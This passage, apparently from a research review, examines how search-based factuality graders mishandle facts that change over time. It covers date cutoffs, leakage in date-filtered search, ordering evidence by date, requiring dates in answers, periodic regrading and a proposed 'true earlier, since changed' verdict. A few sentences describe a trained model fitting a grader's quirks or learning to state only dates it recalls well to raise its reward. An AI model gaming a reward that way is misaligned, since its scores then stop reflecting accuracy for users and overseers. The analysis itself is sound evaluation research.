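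The penalty does more to limit changes that affect whole answers. When the researchers set it too low, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers. With β three times as high, the answers kept their detail. But dropping one name is a small change, so it barely increases the penalty. In practice, the limited number of training steps more likely protects Bob's name, especially if the prompt comes up only a few times.

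### Why ordinary tests would miss it

Researchers usually test a trained model with the same kind of grader that trained it, as Li and colleagues did with their Wikipedia copy, so the model can score well by repeating errors it learned in training. An agent that has learned the outdated answer "seventh" gets full marks on a benchmark whose gold answers are also out of date.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that training against one grader could fit the model to that grader's quirks. To reduce this risk, they used different graders for training and testing, but both rely on Google search and can retrieve the same outdated pages.

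A better test would use questions with a known old answer and a known new one, and count how often the model gives each before and after training. *LiveSearchBench* has some of the data needed. Its pipeline identifies which Wikidata entries are new and which replaced an old value, but the published scores combine the two and don't show how many wrong answers were the old value.

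## How can graders be made to handle changing facts?

Most proposed fixes come from automated fact-checking, where each claim comes with the date it was made. No published study appears to have counted how many false penalties and false rewards any of these fixes prevents in a factuality grader, so the evidence below comes from related tasks.

### Using only evidence from before the claim

In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to check claims by searching the web and opening pages. Each claim has a cutoff, the date of its release. The search tool removes results published after the cutoff, along with any whose publication date it can't determine. The tool that opens pages applies the same test.

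V, Prabhu and Anand (2025), in *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*, set a similar limit when they collected evidence for about 15,000 numerical claims. They added a "before" filter to each search query to restrict results to pages published before a given date. They wanted the search to be realistic, since someone checking a claim when it was made could not have read later pages.

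A cutoff works well for news claims with known dates. For example, a functioning cutoff would have excluded the 2023 figure that one model in the CAAFC study used to confirm a 2020 claim about the Bidens' income.

A grader's cutoff would be the date of the user's question. Suppose a model correctly named Alice as head of Company X in February 2025, a month before Bob replaced her, and someone grades the answer in December. The answer may fail if the search has no cutoff and returns pages about Bob, but it passes with a February cutoff because the search excludes those later pages.

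The cutoff helps much less with a claim about the present, because it excludes evidence that is too new but does not exclude old evidence. If the model answers in December and the grader runs the same day, the cutoff excludes nothing, and the grader can still find the 2023 interview with Alice that supports the stale claim "Alice is the CEO".

Removing undated pages can also remove good evidence. A filter like this would discard roughly half of the pages in the product searches described earlier, because they had no usable date. This helps when the discarded page is an old directory that still lists Alice. But if the company's own leadership page is undated, the filter removes that too, and a support rule might then fail the answer "Bob".

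OpenFC labeled 70.4% of claims correctly on average across six benchmarks, the highest average in its comparison. The other search agents it was directly compared with used the same date filter, so the result doesn't show what the filter contributed. OpenFC also needs many steps to grade long answers. It averaged 9.07 searches and page visits per claim, or about 417 for an answer with 46 claims, while VeriScore makes one search per claim.

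### Pages that change after their date

A date filter works only if a page's contents are as old as its date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using 393 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. For each question, they set Google's "before" filter to the day it opened and collected about 100 pages.

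A third of the pages contained information from after the cutoff. For 71% of questions, at least one page gave strong evidence of the outcome, and for 41%, at least one page stated it outright. Both figures were higher with DuckDuckGo's date filter, at 81% and 55%. A language model made these judgments, which exactly matched those of human annotators on 76% of 134 test documents.

Some sites update a page but keep its original date. One missile database first published in 2017 included launches up to 2023. The main text of a 2016 article was unchanged, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. A third page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. OpenFC's check of publication dates could miss all three.

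A grader would probably encounter fewer of these leaks because it typically reads about ten results per claim instead of 100 per question, and it usually grades recent answers. The share of pages with later information fell from 46% for cutoffs in 2021 and 2022 to 27% for cutoffs in 2025, since the newer pages had had less time to change.

*Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) adds a second check, in which a language model reads the pages dated before the cutoff and looks for descriptions of later events. El Lahib and colleagues did not test any such safeguard, but they recommend either stronger safeguards or saved copies of the web with known dates.

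### Putting the evidence in order

A grader can show the checker how pages relate in time instead of removing them. Eldifrawi and colleagues designed CAAFC to do this. It splits a claim into atomic claims, and a language model lists the primary sources that could settle them, such as official spending records instead of news reports about the spending. CAAFC then queries Google's AI Mode, which summarizes search results using a Gemini model. The query includes the claim's date, a request for timestamped information and the sources to check first.

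The evidence is retrieved in date order and covers both the claim's date and the present. A checker labels each atomic claim true, false or unverifiable, and one false atomic claim makes the whole claim false. The table shows accuracy with Gemma 3 27B as the checker. "Cleaned" means without the mismatches described earlier.

| | Dataset's own evidence, all claims | Dataset's own evidence, cleaned | CAAFC's retrieved evidence, cleaned |
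|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 78.0% | 88.0% | 89.4% |
| CoverBench | 72.9% | 81.0% | 82.9% |
| FACTors | 87.0% | 91.4% | 91.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from the cleaning. The retrieved evidence adds only 0.5 to 1.9 points. On AVeriTeC, the gain is about six of the 443 remaining claims. Eldifrawi and colleagues credit the time order, but the evidence in the last column also comes from different sources, so we don't know how much the order alone helps.

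Order also can't help much if the checker isn't told which date matters. CAAFC's checker decides whether the evidence supports or contradicts a claim, but its instructions have no rule for choosing between periods. This may be why it misjudged the claim about the Surgeon General and masks.

The three steps take about six seconds per claim, so a grader that checked claims one at a time would need more than four minutes for an answer with 46 claims.

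Allein, Augenstein and Moens (2020) tested the effect of order more directly in *Time-Aware Evidence Ranking for Fact-Checking*. They trained three small neural models on claims from 26 fact-checking sites, with up to ten search snippets per claim, and taught the models to rank the snippets by one of four rules. The target ranking excluded snippets without a date.

One of their examples is a claim from 16 March 2018 that a judge had thrown out election results in Pennsylvania. Its four snippets date from 1994, 13 March 2018, 16 March 2018 and June 2018. The next table shows how each rule orders the snippets and by how many percentage points it changed the three models' accuracy (micro F1).

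| Rule | Order of snippets | BiLSTM | RNN | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | June, 16 March, 13 March, 1994 | +2.7 | +3.1 | −1.3 |
| Newest first, nothing after the claim | 16 March, 13 March, 1994 | +1.5 | +2.2 | −7.7 |
| Closest to the claim's date | 16 March, 13 March, June, 1994 | +0.1 | −0.7 | −3.0 |
| Closest to the other snippets | 13 March, 16 March, June, 1994 | −7.7 | +3.0 | +2.0 |
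| Best rule for each site | Varies | +7.4 | +8.5 | +3.6 |

No single rule helped all three models. The large gains in the last row depend on choosing a different rule for each site, and they are probably too high. According to the paper, the choice was based on separate development data. But for the BiLSTM, the chosen rule also had the best test score, or tied for it, on at least 24 of the 26 sites. That would be unlikely without looking at the test scores, especially as a few sites seem to have only about six test claims. Picking the best of four noisy scores for each site raises the average even if none of the rules works.

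A later method does not require choosing a rule. In *Implicit Temporal Reasoning for Evidence-Based Fact-Checking*, Allein, Saelens and colleagues (2023) used publication dates and dates mentioned in the text to place claims and evidence on a shared timeline, which they gave to the classifier. Micro F1 rose by up to 9% on the same dataset, reaching 64.2%.

The best order also depends on the subject. In science, newer evidence often replaces older evidence, so *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (Deng, Wang and Stevenson, 2025) proposes filtering out old studies and giving less weight to those that remain. It cites results on health questions in which using only papers from 2020 onwards, instead of from 1980 onwards, raised F1 from 50.0 to 58.7 but lowered precision from 64.2 to 59.7.

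Dates can also distract a model when they are irrelevant to the question. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) added artificial dates to passages and asked seven models to rank them by relevance. Although the text stayed the same, the average date in the top half of the rankings moved forward by four to 15 months, depending on the model and the test collection. A stronger preference for new pages can also remove the current answer, as HoH's date weighting did for about one question in six.

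Ordering the evidence for each claim separately still misses errors in how events relate to each other. *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a story that the US politician Adam Schiff described a phone call by President Trump before the White House released its memorandum of the call. Both events happened, but the White House released the memorandum a day before Schiff described the call. A grader that splits the story into one atomic claim for each event would find support for both claims and pass the false story.

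### Requiring a date with the answer

"Bob became CEO in March 2025" stays true after Bob leaves the job, unlike "Bob is the CEO." If answers included such dates, a grader could check them against any reliable page that covers the event, however old the page is.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, measured how often models get such dates right. They used databases in which every entry, such as a president's term, has a start date and an end date. A program turns the entries into database queries, and a language model rewrites the queries as ordinary questions. The tested models had to state the dates behind their answers. One model correctly named the current Swedish monarch but gave the wrong date for the start of his reign.

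The table shows results for questions about the present that were built from Wikipedia data. In the second column, an answer counts as correct only if its dates are also right.

| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and dates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.9% | 48.8% | 25.1 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.3% | 32.8% | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.6% | 56.7% | 7.9 |
| Average of eight models | 56.9% | 35.2% | 21.7 |

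On average, the requirement lowered scores by 21.7 percentage points, which means about 38% of the correct answers came with a wrong date. It also changed the ranking. Gemma 2 beat Llama 3.1 by almost five points on answers alone but lost by 24 points when dates counted. The average drop was 42.8 points on a dataset about same-sex marriage laws and 6.2 points on one about Netflix shows. The models tested are all older, and current ones may remember dates better.

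With this repair, a grader would fail a model that correctly names Bob but gives the wrong month, although most users only wanted the name. If a developer used the stricter score as a reward, the model could learn to give dates only for events it recalls well, which are often older ones. The grader also has to keep the date when it extracts the claim. Kim and colleagues used a language model to judge the dates, and it was right 91.1% of the time.

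### Leaving out facts that change

Another option is to grade only facts that don't change. SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), requires each question to have a single, indisputable answer that stays the same over time. Outdated gold answers should therefore be rare, and a score from 2024 remains comparable with one from 2026.

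To apply the same rule to existing questions, a developer needs to identify the ones whose answers can change. Pletenev and colleagues trained a small classifier to do this, and it reached an F1 score of 0.906 across seven languages, compared with 0.807 for GPT-4.1 and 0.637 for random guessing. Using it, they found that changeable questions made up 18% of Natural Questions and 10% on average across the benchmarks they examined. Piryani and colleagues found with RecencyQA that some questions are stable at one time and not at another, so a fixed label can still be wrong.

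Dropping questions about changing facts removes a tenth of a benchmark, but such questions made up most of the chat queries that Pletenev and colleagues collected. A model graded only on stable facts is never scored on whether it knows who holds an office, what the latest figure is or which law is in force. A model that knows every chief executive up to 2022 gets no penalty for naming the wrong one today. If the score is a training reward, it gives the model no incentive to name the current executive instead of a former one.

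A milder version keeps these facts but gives them less weight. Take the earlier example of two answers with 40 claims each, 10 of them about changeable facts, of which 5 have changed since the evidence was saved. With equal weights, the current answer scores 87.5% and the stale one 100%. If each changeable claim counts for only a fifth as much as a stable one, the current answer scores

(30 + 5 × 0.2) / (30 + 10 × 0.2) = 31 / 32 = 96.9%.

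The stale answer still scores 100%. Lower weights narrow the gap but never put the answers in the right order.

Lower weights may not reduce the harm in training. Suppose a policy gives eight answers that are alike except that four name Bob and four name Alice. If an old page supports only Alice and the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, the division cancels out the smaller weight, so the advantages are −1 for Bob and +1 for Alice at any weight above zero.

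### Replacing the evidence and grading again

A grader's operator can also replace old evidence with new evidence at regular intervals. The constant-rate model used earlier for Wikipedia copies gives an idea of how often this is necessary. If facts change at a yearly rate λ and a new copy arrives every I years, the average share of changeable facts that are out of date is

1 − (1 − e^(−λI)) / (λI).

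| New copy | Facts changing at 20% a year | Facts changing at 100% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 9.4% | 36.8% |
| Every three months | 2.5% | 11.5% |
| Every month | 0.8% | 4.1% |

By comparison, about 52% of the first group is wrong in the April 2023 copy by December 2026. Even replacing the copy once a year would remove most of the error for facts that change slowly. The calculation assumes that each new copy is fully up to date, but Wikipedia itself is not.

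The main cost is regrading everything. SAFE costs $0.19 per answer according to its developers and $0.49 according to Zhao and colleagues, so regrading 1,000 answers would cost roughly $190 to $490. Short questions cost less, as the audit by Jiang and colleagues showed. Manual updates are harder to sustain. RealTimeQA, a benchmark whose makers wrote new questions from each week's news, stopped its updates because of the expense, according to Kim and colleagues. Kim and colleagues' own system updates its questions and answers automatically when the database changes.

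New evidence also makes scores harder to compare. If one model scores 80% in January and another scores 82% in July with a newer copy of the evidence, the difference could come from the models or from the copies. Grading both sets of answers with the July copy would mark some January answers wrong that were correct when written, because the facts changed in the spring. The operator has to either generate new answers from the older model or keep the January copy for the January answers. Saving the pages with the dataset, as the researchers did for RIDIC, makes each round repeatable.

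Giving the grader a newer copy of the evidence during training can change the reward for an answer that hasn't changed. If the average reward drops after the evidence is updated, the policy may be no worse than before.

### A verdict for claims that used to be true

None of these repairs separates an outdated claim from an invented one. OpenFC has four verdicts (supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information), but a claim that used to be true could receive any of them. A grader could have a separate verdict for outdated claims. The following example illustrates the idea but is not a published method.

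In December 2025, a model's answer includes the claim "Alice is the CEO of Company X." The search returns a 2023 interview with Alice as CEO, a March 2025 announcement that Bob has replaced her, and an undated directory that lists Alice.

1. The grader attaches the date of the question, December 2025, to the claim.
2. The checker notes which name each page gives and for what date. The directory has no date, so it can't show who is in charge now.
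3. The checker looks for evidence that the claim was ever true. The interview shows that it was true in 2023.
4. The checker looks for evidence that this later changed. The announcement shows that it changed in March 2025.
5. The verdict is "true earlier, since changed".

The next table compares this scheme with the two usual rules, applied literally to the same three pages. Evan is an invented name.

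| Claim | Support rule | Contradiction rule | Three outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is the CEO | Passes | Fails | True |
| Alice is the CEO | Passes | Fails | True earlier, since changed |
| Evan is the CEO | Fails | Fails | False |

The operator still has to decide how many points the middle outcome is worth. If it is worth half a point and each answer has nine other supported claims, the precision reward F / (T + 1) is 0.909 for an answer that names Bob, 0.864 for Alice and 0.818 for Evan. An answer that names nobody gets 0.900. The policy would then get the highest reward by giving the current name, and a higher reward for leaving the name out than for giving an old one.

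If the grader doesn't find the announcement, it detects no change at step 4 and marks the claim about Alice as true. Checkers may also need evidence that states the change explicitly, since the models Ahmed and colleagues tested could apply a stated end date but rarely inferred one. As a partial safeguard, the grader could set a maximum age for evidence, based on how quickly that kind of fact tends to change, and return "unknown" when all the supporting evidence is older.

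### Comparing the repairs

In the table, "untested" means no study cited here has measured the effect on a grader's verdicts. Any text after "untested" is a prediction.

| Repair | False penalties | False rewards | Repeatability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off evidence at the claim's date | Untested; fewer for answers graded late, more where good pages lack dates | Untested; old pages still support stale claims | Limited, since live pages change and filters leak | Low for the filter itself |
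| Order or weight evidence by date | Untested; more if current pages drop out | Untested; fewer if outdated pages drop out | Low with live search, high with saved pages | About 6 seconds per claim in CAAFC |
| Require dates in answers | Untested; a right name with a wrong date fails | Untested; fewer if the grader keeps the dates | High while the database stays the same | Maintaining the database and judging the dates |
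| Leave out changeable facts | None on excluded facts | None on excluded facts, but stale claims go ungraded | High | Low; one classification per question |
| Replace evidence and grade again | Untested; fewer, by calculation | Untested; fewer, by calculation | Low unless the operator saves every copy | Full grading cost each time |
| Add "true earlier, since changed" | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested; the checker must date every page |

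A cutoff and regular replacement work well together, because the cutoff keeps out evidence that is too new for the answer and replacement reduces evidence that is too old. Neither helps a checker choose between two pages that both pass the filter. The document filtering tested on TREKBENCH-CTRL also did little or nothing to help with real outdated pages.
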